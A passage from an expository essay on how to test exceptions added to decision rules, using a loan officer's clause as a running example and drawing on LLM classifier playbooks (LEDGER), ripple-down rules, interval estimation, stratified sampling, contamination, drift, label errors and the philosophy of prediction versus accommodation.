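Only half credit gives scores that add up to the rule's actual net gain of 6. But the officer wants to know whether to keep the clause, and removal shows that the recent-move clause should not be kept, which half credit would have left undecided.

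If an officer states the same exception twice in different words, removing either copy alone changes nothing, so both seem worthless. The coder should therefore also remove overlapping exceptions together. In this example, that would reveal a net gain of 8 among the 16 shared applicants.

When one exception modifies another, the coder should keep the outer exception in place and compare the rule with and without the nested one. The guarantor clause modifies the six-month clause, so it can change predictions only for the 50 applicants in new jobs. The six-month clause is wrong about 20 of them, so the guarantor clause has to beat a base rate of 40%. If five of the 50 have a guarantor, and four of those five would repay, the guarantor clause produces four fixes and one regression.

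### LEDGER, a system that keeps a record for each rule

Badhe and Tiwari built LEDGER, a system that relies on citations. Organisations often put a written policy into a language model's prompt and ask the model to classify posts or contract terms. LEDGER leaves the policy and the classifier unchanged and adds a "playbook" of about ten short rules. A stronger model writes the rules after seeing the training cases that the classifier gets wrong with the policy alone and 120 cases that it gets right.

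Each section of the policy lists exceptions before the rules that define a violation. One exception treats swearing for emphasis as normal speech. Every rule, including each exception, has its own "do not apply when" condition. The condition for this exception excludes language used to insult a particular person. For each post, the classifier returns a verdict, a one-sentence reason and the identifiers of the rules that determined the verdict.

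LEDGER uses these citations to count each rule's fixes, regressions, preserves and misses on the training data. It locks a rule against further editing if the rule has more fixes than regressions, does not add to false accusations on posts about protected groups, and reaches 80% on both clause accuracy and fix precision. Clause accuracy is the share of cases citing the rule that end up right, and fix precision is fixes / (fixes + regressions). LEDGER deletes unlocked rules that no training case cites and most unlocked rules that do net harm, and has the stronger model rewrite the rest. It accepts a new version of the playbook only if the playbook as a whole scores better on training and validation data.

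In the loan example, fix precision equals exception precision because the six-month clause reverses the answer every time it fires. In LEDGER, a rule often fires where the policy alone already led to the right verdict. One hate-speech rule had a clause accuracy of 82% (96 of 117 citing posts), but 93 of those 96 verdicts were right without the rule. It made 3 fixes and 2 regressions, for a fix precision of 60%, so LEDGER did not lock it.

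Badhe and Tiwari tested playbooks written by Google's Gemini 4 Argon on three collections, with the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the classifier. The classifier had to label social media posts from HateXplain and Social Bias Frames as hate speech, offensive or normal. For Unfair-ToS, it had to label terms from consumer contracts as compliant or as unfair in one of two ways.

| | HateXplain | Social Bias Frames | Unfair-ToS |
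|---|---|---|---|
| Training / validation / test cases | 480 / 200 / 500 | 240 / 100 / 350 | 480 / 200 / 350 |
| Rules in the playbook | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Accuracy, policy alone | 60.2% | 73.1% | 75.1% |
| Accuracy with playbook | 68.6% | 80.0% | 85.7% |
| Macro-F1, policy alone | 58.9% | 69.5% | 74.9% |
| Macro-F1 with playbook | 68.4% | 73.7% | 86.0% |
| Test fixes / regressions | 79 / 37 | 49 / 25 | 46 / 9 |

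Macro-F1 averages a combined score for precision and recall over the categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones. It rose on all three collections, but false positives fell on only two. On HateXplain, the share of non-hateful posts about eight tracked groups that the classifier called hate speech fell from 41% to 17%. On Social Bias Frames, the corresponding share rose from 7% to 19%, though that is a change from 2 to 5 posts out of 27. On Unfair-ToS, false positives on the tracked contract topics fell from 19% to 10%.

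The rules also helped models that did not write them. Badhe and Tiwari had Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 each write a HateXplain playbook, then gave both playbooks to three classifiers. The six combinations produced 62 to 95 fixes and 28 to 44 regressions on the test posts, and macro-F1 rose by 5.7 to 15.0 points.

#### Whether the training records hold on new cases

Published results for individual rules cover only the HateXplain training posts. The six exceptions in the HateXplain playbook account for 75 of the 80 fixes and 34 of the 37 regressions credited to its ten rules. The exception for emphatic swearing did best, with 19 fixes and 3 regressions, and was the only rule that LEDGER locked. An exception that downgrades hostile complaints about groups from hate speech to offensive had 16 fixes and 8 regressions. But 25 of the 63 posts where it was cited were misses, meaning they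 were wrong both with and without the playbook, which is possible because there are three labels.

The playbook's overall record held up well. The rules' 80 fixes and 37 regressions on 480 training posts compare with 79 and 37 on 500 test posts. Fixes made up 68% of the combined total both times. (The training figures may count some posts twice, as posts cited 1.13 rules on average.)

Badhe and Tiwari do not break the test results down by rule, so we don't know whether each rule matched its earlier record. The emphatic-swearing exception could have fallen well short of its 86% fix precision while another rule improved, and the totals would look the same. They could check this with little extra work, because the classifier cited a rule on 99.6% of the test posts.

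Some indirect evidence suggests that the records are useful. In three other runs, Badhe and Tiwari compared the first draft of a playbook with the version LEDGER produced after using the records to lock, rewrite and delete rules. On test cases, fixes minus regressions rose from 6 to 28 on HateXplain with a smaller training set, from 17 to 22 on Social Bias Frames, and from 29 to 37 on Unfair-ToS. However, producing the later versions also gave the stronger model another pass over its errors, so the improvement may not come from the records. The best HateXplain playbook was also a first draft, with nine of its ten rules still labeled "repair".

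Citations are also the model's report of which rules it used. A classifier may cite an exception that made no difference, or change its answer because of a rule it doesn't cite. Badhe and Tiwari acknowledge that citations don't prove what caused a verdict, but report that editing or deleting a rule mostly changed the cases that cited it. Removing each rule in turn and rerunning the classifier on the test posts would check whether the citations match the rules that affected the verdicts. This would take ten extra runs for a ten-rule playbook.

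Their comparison with simpler methods shows how much regressions matter. When the stronger model saw only the errors and wrote a flat list of rules, the HateXplain playbook fixed 89 errors, more than LEDGER's 79, but it also caused 96 regressions, and accuracy fell from 60.2% to 58.8%. In a third method, the model saw right answers as well as errors and rewrote the whole playbook over three rounds. This produced 68 fixes and 27 regressions, for an accuracy of 68.4%, one test post short of LEDGER. On that collection, most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from showing the rule-writer cases that the policy already handles correctly, and little from keeping a separate record for each rule. An auditor still needs those records to decide which exception to drop.

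### Ripple-down rules and the check against past cases

By the end of the 1980s, builders of medical expert systems were checking new exceptions against cases their systems had already handled correctly. Paul Compton and Bob Jansen maintained GARVAN-ES1, a program that interpreted thyroid tests at the Garvan Institute in Sydney. They concluded that experts justify their decisions rather than report how they reach them, and that the justification depends on the case. Their method, ripple-down rules, therefore leaves a faulty rule in place and attaches an exception that applies only where that rule would have given its answer.

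The system stores each case that prompts a change as a "cornerstone case". *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) quotes Compton and Jansen's instruction to recheck the interpretations of all the cornerstone cases after every change. *An Implementation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, by Preston, Compton and colleagues, describes a later version that rejects any new rule that would change a stored case's conclusion.

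In an example from Gaines and Compton, a rule gave a patient diagnosis 11 when the correct one was 15. The only earlier patient under that rule did have diagnosis 11, so the exception had to apply to the new patient but not the old one. The expert compared their records. Unlike the old record, the new one listed the patient as sick and not ovulatory, and it included an entry for a borderline hormone reading. The expert chose "sick" as the condition, but either of the other differences would also have met this requirement.

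A check against past cases rejects an exception that makes the rule wrong about cases it used to get right. It would reject an exception that refuses everybody under 50, for example, when several of the loan officer's 19 good borrowers are under 50. But all three repairs for Novak would pass this check, including the list of names. Preston and colleagues say that the check is "not total validation".

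The method was practical, though. Gaines and Compton report that experts added about two rules a day to GARVAN-ES1 before the change to ripple-down rules and ten an hour afterward. The method has also stayed in use longer than the medical systems it came from. *Paul Compton's home page* describes using ripple-down rules as a wrapper around another system, whose answer stands unless an exception overrides it. A 2023 study listed there did this for credit-risk models with too few training examples of some kinds of case. LEDGER has much the same structure, with a written policy and a language model inside the wrapper.

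Gaines and Compton also measured how much worse rules do on new cases than on the cases they were learned from. They split 43,472 thyroid cases from 1979 to 1990 into eight successive blocks, and had their program learn a set of ripple-down rules from each block. Each set was wrong on 0.5% to 1.6% of the cases in its own block and 3.8% to 8.2% of the cases in the next block, so its error rate was five to nine times as high on the new cases. Changes in hospital procedure explain part of the increase. The figures cover whole sets of rules, so they don't show how many individual exceptions failed.

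## Choosing new cases on which the exception can fail

A new case can test an exception's precision only if the exception applies to it. Suppose an exception clause applies to 5% of the applicants in the rule's scope. Among 200 random applicants, about 10 will meet its condition, and the other 190 won't affect its measured precision. If 6 of the 10 are true exceptions, the observed precision is 60%, but the precision among all such applicants could easily be as low as 31% or as high as 83%. The clause would make the rule worse if its precision were 31%, but would be well worth having if it were 83%.

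### How many firings are enough

The range from 31% to 83% is a 95% Wilson interval. If a clause fires n times and a share p of those cases are true exceptions, the interval is

(np + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z / (n + z²) × √(np(1 − p) + z²/4)

where z is 1.96. About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true precision. The table shows how slowly the interval narrows when the observed precision stays at 60%.

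| Firings | True exceptions among them | 95% interval for precision | Random cases needed if the clause fires on 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 31% to 83% | 200 |
| 50 | 30 | 46% to 72% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% | 2,000 |
| 200 | 120 | 53% to 67% | 4,000 |

The second row matches the six-month clause's result in the earlier test on 400 loans. The whole interval is far above the 10% base rate, which is good evidence that the clause is predictive. But the interval includes 50%, the break-even point for equal costs, so those loans don't establish that the clause improves the rule. The district 12 clause was right in 2 of 20 cases, which gives an interval of 3% to 30%. The clause may be absorbing, as it appeared to be, or people in that district may default three times as often as other applicants.

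Anglin (2026) points out in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* that the sample size n is the number of firings for precision and the number of true exceptions for recall. With 40 defaulters, the six-month clause's recall of 75% has an interval of 60% to 86%. Anglin also calculates how many cases a researcher needs to plan for. If the true precision is 70%, a margin of 10 percentage points either way takes about 78 firings, and a margin of 5 points takes 320.

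Many researchers use a simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), which works badly in small samples. If a clause applies to three cases and is right each time, this formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's gives 44% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of language models and found that even with 100 questions, the simpler formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

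Both formulas assume the cases are independent. Suppose the 50 people in new jobs work for only 10 employers, five at each, so one round of redundancies could decide five outcomes. Anglin's correction divides the number of cases by 1 + ρ(B − 1), where B is the number of cases in each group and ρ measures how similar outcomes are within a group. If ρ is 0.2, the 50 cases count as about 28 independent ones. A further correction for having only 10 groups reduces that to about 21, and the interval widens to 39–78%.

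Running a language model repeatedly on one case doesn't produce independent cases either. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tests strategic reasoning in games, and many of its trials share a prompt and a game. Intervals that accounted for this overlap were a median of 4.1 times as wide as those that treated every trial as independent.

### Oversampling the cases where the exception fires

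A coder can find more cases where an exception fires for the same effort, because an applier can decide whether a clause fires before anyone looks up the outcome. Suppose another branch has lent to 10,000 people who earned above 40,000. It applied no exceptions, and the officer has never seen its files. Looking up how a loan ended is slow, so the coder has time for only 600. A program checks the job start dates and finds 500 borrowers who were in new jobs. The coder then looks up a random 200 of them and a random 400 of the other 9,500.

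| | Borrowers | Outcomes looked up | Defaults found | Estimated defaults in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause fires | 500 | 200 | 120 | 300 |
| Clause does not fire | 9,500 | 400 | 8 | 190 |

The first row alone gives an estimate of precision, 120 out of 200, or 60%. The interval, 53% to 67%, is now entirely above 50%. If the coder had looked up 600 borrowers at random, only about 30 would have been in new jobs, and the interval would have run from 42% to 75%.

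Recall also depends on the defaults the clause missed, so it needs both rows. The clause caught 120 of the 128 defaults found, or 94%, but that figure is far too high, because the coder looked up 40% of the borrowers in new jobs and only 4% of the others. To correct it, the coder gives each borrower in the sample a weight equal to the size of the group divided by the number looked up. The weights are 500/200 = 2.5 where the clause fires and 9,500/400 = 23.75 where it does not. Recall is then

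(120 × 2.5) / (120 × 2.5 + 8 × 23.75) = 300 / 490

or about 61%. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) gives a general form of this ratio, for samples in which every case has its own chance of selection.

The counts have to be weighted before they are divided. Gray, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons*, instead describe scoring each group separately and averaging the scores in proportion to group size. Averaging recall this way would go badly wrong here, because recall is 100% among borrowers on whom the clause fires and 0% among the rest. The average would be 5%, the share of borrowers on whom the clause fires, regardless of who defaulted.

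The estimate of 61% is rough because it is based on only eight missed defaults. The uncertainty in that number alone means recall could be anywhere from about 45% to 76%. A smaller sample could make the estimate badly misleading. If the coder had looked up 50 borrowers outside the clause, we would expect one default among them. There would be a 37% chance of finding none, which would make recall look perfect, and a 26% chance of finding two or more, which would at least double the apparent number of misses. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) describes the same problem with another kind of rare error. Its remedy is to sample more heavily where errors are likely and then reweight.

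For the loans, this could mean looking up more borrowers who had missed payments on other debts. Gray and colleagues used a similar method at the Reserve Bank of Australia to check how well a language model found paragraphs about wages in notes of interviews with firms. The model classified only 7% of paragraphs as about wages, so a random 600 would include about 42 such paragraphs. In a simulation, taking 60 paragraphs from each of ten bands of the model's score reduced the typical error in recall from 3.4 to 1.4 percentage points.

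According to *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), a bad guess about where the errors are wastes effort but does not bias the result, provided that the coder samples at random within each group and weights correctly. Every case must also have some chance of selection. How much effort a good guess saves varies widely. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) estimated classifiers' error rates by dividing cases into groups and favouring suspicious cases within each. On images of handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong 1% of the time, the mean squared error with 100 labels was about a ninth of that from random sampling. On credit defaults, where the classifier was wrong 19% of the time, the method reduced that error by only about 30% with 500 labels.

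### Three kinds of test case

Even after the clause has applied to 200 cases, it may be unclear why it works. If most people in new jobs at the other branch also live in a struggling district, the six-month clause will seem to work even though the real problem is the address. It would then beat chance only while new jobs and struggling districts went together. Three kinds of case can separate the stated condition from everything else about Novak, who earned 52,000, had held the job for four months and lived in district 12.

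| Kind of case | Example | If the exception is predictive | If it has only memorised Novak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the condition but looks unlike the old counterexample | A surgeon in district 4 who earns 140,000 and started two months ago | Such people default well above the base rate | They default at about the base rate |
| Resembles the old counterexample but does not meet the condition | A clerk in district 12 who earns 52,000 and has held the job for nine years | Such people default no more often than other settled applicants | They default at the base rate if Novak was a fluke, and more often if some other shared feature was to blame |
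| Matched pair that differs only in the condition | Two clerks with the same income, district and employer, one hired four months ago and one four years ago | The newer employee defaults more often | Both default equally often |

A high default rate among the lookalikes doesn't by itself refute the six-month clause. New jobs and district 12 could both be risky, and the officer would then need two exceptions. The matched pairs help test the clause because they hold the district fixed.

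In a test of the officer's own decisions, an officer who has really adopted the six-month clause will refuse the surgeon and approve the long-serving clerk, while one who merely remembers Novak may do the opposite. (Psychologists use lookalikes in a similar way to find out how people remember exceptions.)

Coders can write matched pairs themselves when someone can work out the right answer, as with a written policy. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) did this for ten collections of language tasks in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. In one task, a model judges whether a sentence matches two photographs, and changing "two" to "three" in a sentence about dogs makes a true description false. Models scored up to 25% lower on the edited items than on the originals. Gardner and colleagues advise against looking at a model's answers while writing the edits, because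 that tailors the test to one model's weaknesses. They also warn that the edited items can reveal a failure but can't confirm that a model is right about all the nearby cases nobody wrote.

A pair should count as correct only if the model gets both cases right. A model that always refuses gets one case in every pair right, so it scores 50% on single cases and 0% on pairs. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?*, found a similar gap in a small model that chooses among listed actions. One of their policies releases a payment unless the request is past the deadline, and the two paired cases differ only in whether the request is late. The model got 55% of single cases right, but it got both cases right in only 30% of the 150 pairs. After training on similar pairs, it got both right 98.7% of the time.

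That result doesn't prove that the model uses the stated exception. It may have learned from the training pairs that late requests lead to refusal, and it might refuse them under any policy. Rajput and colleagues proposed a test that keeps the facts fixed and changes or deletes the rule, but they had not yet run it. The training produced no convincing improvement on real rules written by people.

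Nobody can tell whether an invented borrower would repay, so testing the six-month clause against defaults requires pairs of real borrowers. Suppose the coder finds 40 pairs. In 23, only the newer employee defaulted, in 1 only the settled employee did, and in the other 16 both had the same outcome. Pairs with the same outcome don't count for or against the clause, and a split of 23 to 1 would be very unlikely if the condition made no difference. But real pairs never match perfectly. People who often change jobs may differ from their colleagues in ways the bank's files don't record.

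The coder should report the three kinds of case separately and leave them out of the main precision figure, because they were chosen to be untypical. To estimate ordinary precision, the coder still needs randomly chosen firings or fresh cases from the usual source, like the five new worlds on which Batzoglou rechecks each exception in ABD.

### Near-duplicates and changed populations

A case can be new to the officer and still repeat an old one. Suppose Novak ran a shop with six partners, all living in district 12, and all seven defaulted when it closed. If the partners' loans are among the new cases, the district 12 clause is right in 8 of 26 cases instead of 2 of 20, and its precision rises from 10% to 31%. But the six extra successes come from the same event that led the officer to write the clause. Letting information from the old cases into the test in this way is called leakage. It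 can be prevented by grouping related cases, so that anyone connected with Novak's shop counts as part of the old counterexample.

When the speaker is a language model, the old cases include everything in its training data, and simple searches miss most of the overlap between that data and new cases. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that set essentially the same task as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in another set. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

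Removing the duplicated questions from a test may not be enough. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in a reasoning test, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. Related tests mostly showed no gain. A coder should therefore include some cases from a separate source, such as another bank. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), an audit of brain-scan collections, scores each model on the official test, on the same test without duplicates, and on outside scans. It warns that when removing duplicates leaves a score unchanged, people often wrongly take this as proof that the collection was sound.

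Drift, a change in the population, can make a good exception look bad, the opposite of what leakage does. Suppose that 70% of borrowers in new temporary jobs default, compared with 20% of those in new permanent jobs. When the officer writes the six-month clause, four in five new jobs are temporary, so its precision is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%. A hospital then opens and hires hundreds of permanent staff, leaving only one new job in five temporary. Precision falls to 30%, although borrowers in each kind of job are as likely to repay as before. The clause, sound when the officer wrote it, now refuses more good borrowers than bad ones.

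To tell drift from memorisation, the coder needs two sets of new cases, one from the period when the officer wrote the clause and one from later. An absorbing exception will do no better than chance on either set, while an exception affected by drift will do well on the first set and worse on the second.

It is also easy to blame drift when an exception fails, so the officer should have other evidence of it. The bank could check from its files whether temporary jobs have become less common, and whether default rates within each type of job have stayed the same. Gray and colleagues describe evidence of this sort for an economic model. The Reserve Bank's standard model put Australian wage growth at 2.7% in the year to September 2022, but the actual figure was 3.4%. The model didn't capture a shortage of skilled workers very well, but firms had been describing staff shortages in their interviews.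 Adding indicators from the interview notes would have cut the error from 0.7 to about 0.2 percentage points.

### Counterexamples that are mistakes

Novak may not have defaulted. If a clerk credited the repayments to the wrong account, the main clause was right about Novak, and any exception added to explain the default is really fitted to a clerical error. Such an exception would pick out future defaulters only by luck.

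Even a low error rate can produce many false counterexamples when real ones are rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 borrowers default and clerks wrongly record 1% of the other 970 as defaulters. The bank's files will show about 40 defaults, of which about a quarter are mistakes.

Programs that learn rules from data face the same problem. *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories* (Shakerin, Salazar and Gupta, 2017) describes a method that looks for patterns among the cases that contradict a general rule and turns those patterns into exceptions. This approach led to a program called FOLD, which individually lists the cases it identifies as noise, according to *Induction of Non-monotonic Logic Programs To Explain Statistical Learning Models* (2019). Like the officer's list of names, this makes no prediction about anyone else, so it is the right repair for a clerical error. But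 the first known instance of a real exception may also show no pattern yet, so a program can mistake it for noise.

Systematic mistakes are harder to detect than random ones. If the bank's software records a default whenever a borrower's payday changes, it will wrongly mark many people who have just started new jobs as having defaulted. The six-month clause will then predict the bank's records well on new cases, even if it doesn't predict who fails to repay. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) found a similar problem in language models, where wrong labels on examples did more harm when they all favoured the same wrong answer.

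Someone should therefore recheck each counterexample before the coder credits any repair with covering it. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) separates apparent errors where the model was wrong from those where the grader misjudged a correct answer and those where the question or reference answer was faulty. The procedure has four steps when adapted to the loans.

1. Give the checker the original payment records, without the rule, its prediction or the proposed exception.
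2. Mix the counterexamples with cases the rule got right. If the checker sees only the rule's failures, every correction will favour the rule.
3. Have a second person confirm any change, because relabelling can introduce new errors, as *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) notes.
4. Mark each counterexample as real, mistaken, outside the scope or unsettled. Novak would be outside the scope if the income of 52,000 included a one-off bonus that the bank doesn't count, and unsettled if the loan was repaid in full a month late and colleagues disagree about whether that is a default.

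The last category is also common in tests of language models. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found questions with duplicate options, questions whose answers depended on a convention, and errors that benchmark writers had copied from older collections.

Most counterexamples that look like data errors will probably turn out to be real. *Physics* (2025), which presents a set of university-level problems, reports a check of 157 reference answers that two language models had both contradicted with the same alternative. Solving the problems independently revealed 8 apparent errors, and a second checker confirmed 6 of them. Someone who dismisses counterexamples as data errors without checking them would therefore often be wrong.

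If the record of Novak's default turns out to be wrong, no case supports any of the officer's three repairs. The coder can still test the six-month clause on new borrowers, because people in new jobs may default more often even if Novak did not.

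## Recording whether the exception came before or after the counterexample

The loan officer wrote the six-month clause because Novak had defaulted, so the fact that the clause covers Novak doesn't count in its favor. If the officer had written it a year earlier, believing that new jobs often fall through, it would have correctly predicted Novak's default. The wording is the same either way, but many people would trust the clause more if it had come before the default. Philosophers of science have long argued about whether they should. To gather evidence on the question, a coder needs to know when the speaker stated each exception and what the speaker had seen by then.

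### Keeping a log of the rule

The coder saves each version of the rule with its date and a list of the cases the speaker had seen by then. Suppose the officer's first version contained an exception for people under notice of dismissal, and a later borrower, Bauer, defaulted after nine months in a job.

| Version | Loans seen | Change | Counterexamples the new wording covers | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
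| 1 | 0 | "unless the applicant is under notice of dismissal" | none | early |
| 2 | 20 | adds "unless the applicant started the job less than six months ago" | Novak | late |
| 3 | 31 | changes "six months" to "a year" | Novak, Bauer | late |

An exception is early if the speaker stated it before seeing any counterexample that it covers, and late otherwise. If the officer had added the dismissal clause the day after Novak defaulted, the clause would still be early, because Novak was not under notice and so the clause doesn't cover that default.

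The officer might protest that Novak had nothing to do with the six-month clause. Dellsén (2025) would take this seriously, because *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* defines a hypothesis as "accommodating" data only if someone designed it to fit them. Otherwise the hypothesis "predicts" the data, even if they are older. In this sense, Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts a shift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers already knew about, since the shift seemingly played no part in the construction of the theory. The definition is sensible, but a coder can't check what the officer was thinking. Labelling exceptions by what the officer had seen will sometimes mark an independent idea as late, but this is a smaller problem than letting speakers choose their own labels.

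A reworded exception counts as a new one. The coder should keep scoring the six-month wording after the officer replaces it, since the change may have made the rule worse. Exceptions that the officer drops also stay in the log. Otherwise an officer could state fifty early exceptions, keep only the three that worked, and appear better at predicting new cases than they are.

The coder then scores the early and late exceptions on the same new cases, all of which must come after the last exception in the comparison. Otherwise, changes in the loans from one year to the next could produce a difference in scores unrelated to whether an exception came before or after its counterexample.

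### Separating timing from what goes with it

Ordinary logs can still mislead, because early and late exceptions also differ in other ways, most obviously in the amount of data behind them. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, discuss two imaginary scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Penny builds a theory on part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie waits for all the data before proposing a theory. If Annie's theory does better later, the reason may be that she had more data when she proposed it. Similarly, a bank officer may write early exceptions in the first week and late ones after hundreds of loans.

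Other differences favour early exceptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that people who state a hypothesis in advance usually have some reason for it from earlier knowledge. He thought this reason strengthened the hypothesis, and that a mere guess gained nothing from coming first. Officers are also likely to anticipate common, well-understood risks, which leaves rare, puzzling ones for later. Careful officers may also write more of their exceptions in advance.

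An experiment can remove most of these differences:

1. Give 200 loan officers the same main clause, and assign half of them at random to an early group and half to a late group.
2. Have every officer read 40 old files. In the early group's files, all 40 borrowers repaid. In the late group's files, 36 repaid and 4 defaulted.
3. Ask each officer for exactly one exception, and freeze it.
4. Score all 200 exceptions on the same new loans, and compare the two groups, counting each officer as one observation.

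Everyone reads 40 files, so the late group can't predict better just by having read more. It does have more useful information, since four defaults reveal more about who defaults than four further repayments would. No design can remove that advantage entirely, because learning from a counterexample is part of writing an exception late.

The late group may also have a motive to distort. Peter Lipton's "fudging explanation", also described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people who need a theory to fit a known result may force it to fit, even if that makes it less coherent with everything else they believe. A third group of officers could help measure this. They would read the same files as the late group, but would be told that the rule belonged to a competitor. If their exceptions predicted new cases better than those of officers repairing their own bank's rule, the wish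 to save the rule would be a likely cause.

The experiment is much cheaper with language models, but each exception has to come from a fresh session. A model has probably read about loan defaults in training, so calling an exception "early" can only mean that no counterexample had yet appeared in the model's prompt.

### Three correct firings out of three

Suppose the officer freezes the six-month clause, and it then applies to three new applicants, all of whom default. If the clause has a precision of 60%, the chance of this is 0.6³ = 0.216. If it only matches the base rate of 10%, the chance is 0.1³ = 0.001. The result is 216 times more likely if the clause is predictive than if it is absorbing. Someone who had put the odds at 20 to 1 against the clause being predictive should now put them at 216 to 20 in favour, a probability of about 92%.

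The same three defaults would be worth far less if the officer had written the clause to cover them. An officer who keeps trying conditions until one fits all three will finish with a perfect record whether or not the condition predicts anything, so the ratio would be close to 1. (How close depends on how many candidate exceptions could have fitted.)

Three successes are limited evidence even for an exception frozen in advance. They are only 8 times as likely if the exception's precision is 60% as if it is 30%. If a fourth applicant meets the condition and repays, the factor of 216 drops to 96, because the probability of repayment is 0.4 if the precision is 60% and 0.9 if it is 10%. The three defaults must also be independent, and the log must be complete. If the officer had frozen 100 useless exceptions and each had applied to three applicants, there would be about a 10% chance that at least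 one had a perfect record.

### Whether timing matters in itself

Popper thought that only risky predictions, which could easily have turned out false, support a theory. He distrusted untestable repairs because they give a theory no new way to fail. This objection applies to the list of names no matter when the officer writes it. It doesn't apply to the six-month clause, even if the officer writes it the day after Novak's default, because the clause makes risky predictions about new applicants.

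Lakatos's classroom dialogue about polyhedra supports this distinction. One pupil, practising what Lakatos calls exception-barring, accepts that the hollow cube is a real polyhedron and restricts Euler's theorem to polyhedra without cavities, then adds further restrictions as other counterexamples appear. But nobody knows whether the list of exceptions is complete. Restricting the theorem to convex polyhedra is safer, but it excludes many shapes for which the equation holds. Lakatos preferred to find the step in the proof that the counterexample violates and make that step a condition of the theorem.

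The officer could similarly ask why an income above 40,000 was supposed to lead to repayment. Presumably the income was expected to continue. An exception for "income that is unlikely to continue" would cover both a new job and a contract about to expire, once the officer had defined "unlikely". All these repairs come after a counterexample, but some are much better than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos in his later work judged a series of revisions by whether each predicted some new fact and whether such predictions came true.

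Dellsén objects to the extreme view that data can never support a hypothesis built to fit them, because it has an absurd consequence. The officer's original rule correctly predicted 19 repayments and was wrong about Novak. The officer then added the six-month exception to make the rule fit all 20 loans. On the extreme view, 19 loans would still support the original rule, but none would support the better one.

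The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simpler counterexample from Deborah Mayo. A teacher averages the test scores of every student in a class and announces the result. The teacher built this claim entirely from the scores, yet they support it as well as any evidence could. Mayo judges such support by how likely the claim was to pass the test if it were false. An exception found by searching through Novak's file can easily be wrong, unlike an average calculated correctly from every score.

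#### Timing as a sign of something else

Most defenders of prediction now hold a weaker view, that successful prediction is a sign of some other good feature. Patrick Maher supports this view with a thought experiment. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down 100 results in advance, ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Nearly everyone would trust the second person, because 99 lucky guesses are so improbable that this person must know something about the coin.

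Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. The person who watched them then seems about as trustworthy as the one who predicted them, since anyone can now see the pattern. On Lange's account, timing matters when we can't tell whether a hypothesis describes a real pattern or just strings together unrelated facts. We can't yet tell which the district 12 clause does. If six of the next seven defaulters lived in district 12, we would no longer care much when the officer had thought of the clause.

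For Hitchcock and Sober, the hidden feature is whether someone overfitted the data, meaning that they matched accidental details as well as the real pattern. They suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against this. One safeguard is the Akaike criterion, which scores a model M as

log Pr(data | L(M)) − k

where L(M) is the version of the model that fits the data best and k is the number of adjustable parts. An exception with adjustable limits on job length, income and age has two more such parts than one with a limit on job length alone. It must therefore improve the log-probability of the data by more than 2 to get a better score.

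Hitchcock and Sober see no further reason to care who predicted what if Penny and Annie propose the same theory, or if anyone can calculate and compare their theories' scores. Timing helps an outsider who doesn't know what the theories are or how the scientists built them, because Penny's successful predictions are then evidence that she didn't overfit.

That last step is open to dispute. It rests on two comparisons of probabilities, and at least one critic sees no good reason to accept the second and finds an implication in the argument that favours accommodation. The inference could easily go wrong at a bank. If one struggling factory caused the defaults in both the old and the new data, an overfitted clause about district 12 would predict the new defaults very well and would fail only when the factory closed.

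Dellsén argues that accommodation has an advantage of its own. A scientist already committed to a hypothesis has a motive to falsify new data to fit it, but nobody could have falsified the old data to fit a hypothesis that did not yet exist. Learning that a hypothesis accommodates its data should therefore make us somewhat more confident in the data, and through them in the hypothesis, unless we were already certain that the data had not been falsified. Dellsén thinks this can hold alongside the advantages of prediction, and mentions that scientists tune climate models to existing records, so sceptics cannot accuse them of doctoring those records to fit the models. In a test of exceptions, someone other than the officer who froze the exception should record which borrowers default.

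#### How quickly new cases outweigh timing

If timing is only a sign of whether an exception is predictive, it should matter less as new cases come in, and a small calculation confirms this. Suppose an experiment like the one above found that half of early exceptions and one in ten late exceptions have a precision of 60%, and that the rest match the 10% base rate. The table gives the probability that an exception is predictive after different results on new cases.

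| Result on new cases | Early exception | Late exception |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 10% |
| Right 3 times out of 3 | 99.5% | 96% |
| Right 5 times out of 5 | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| Right 2 times out of 20 | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |

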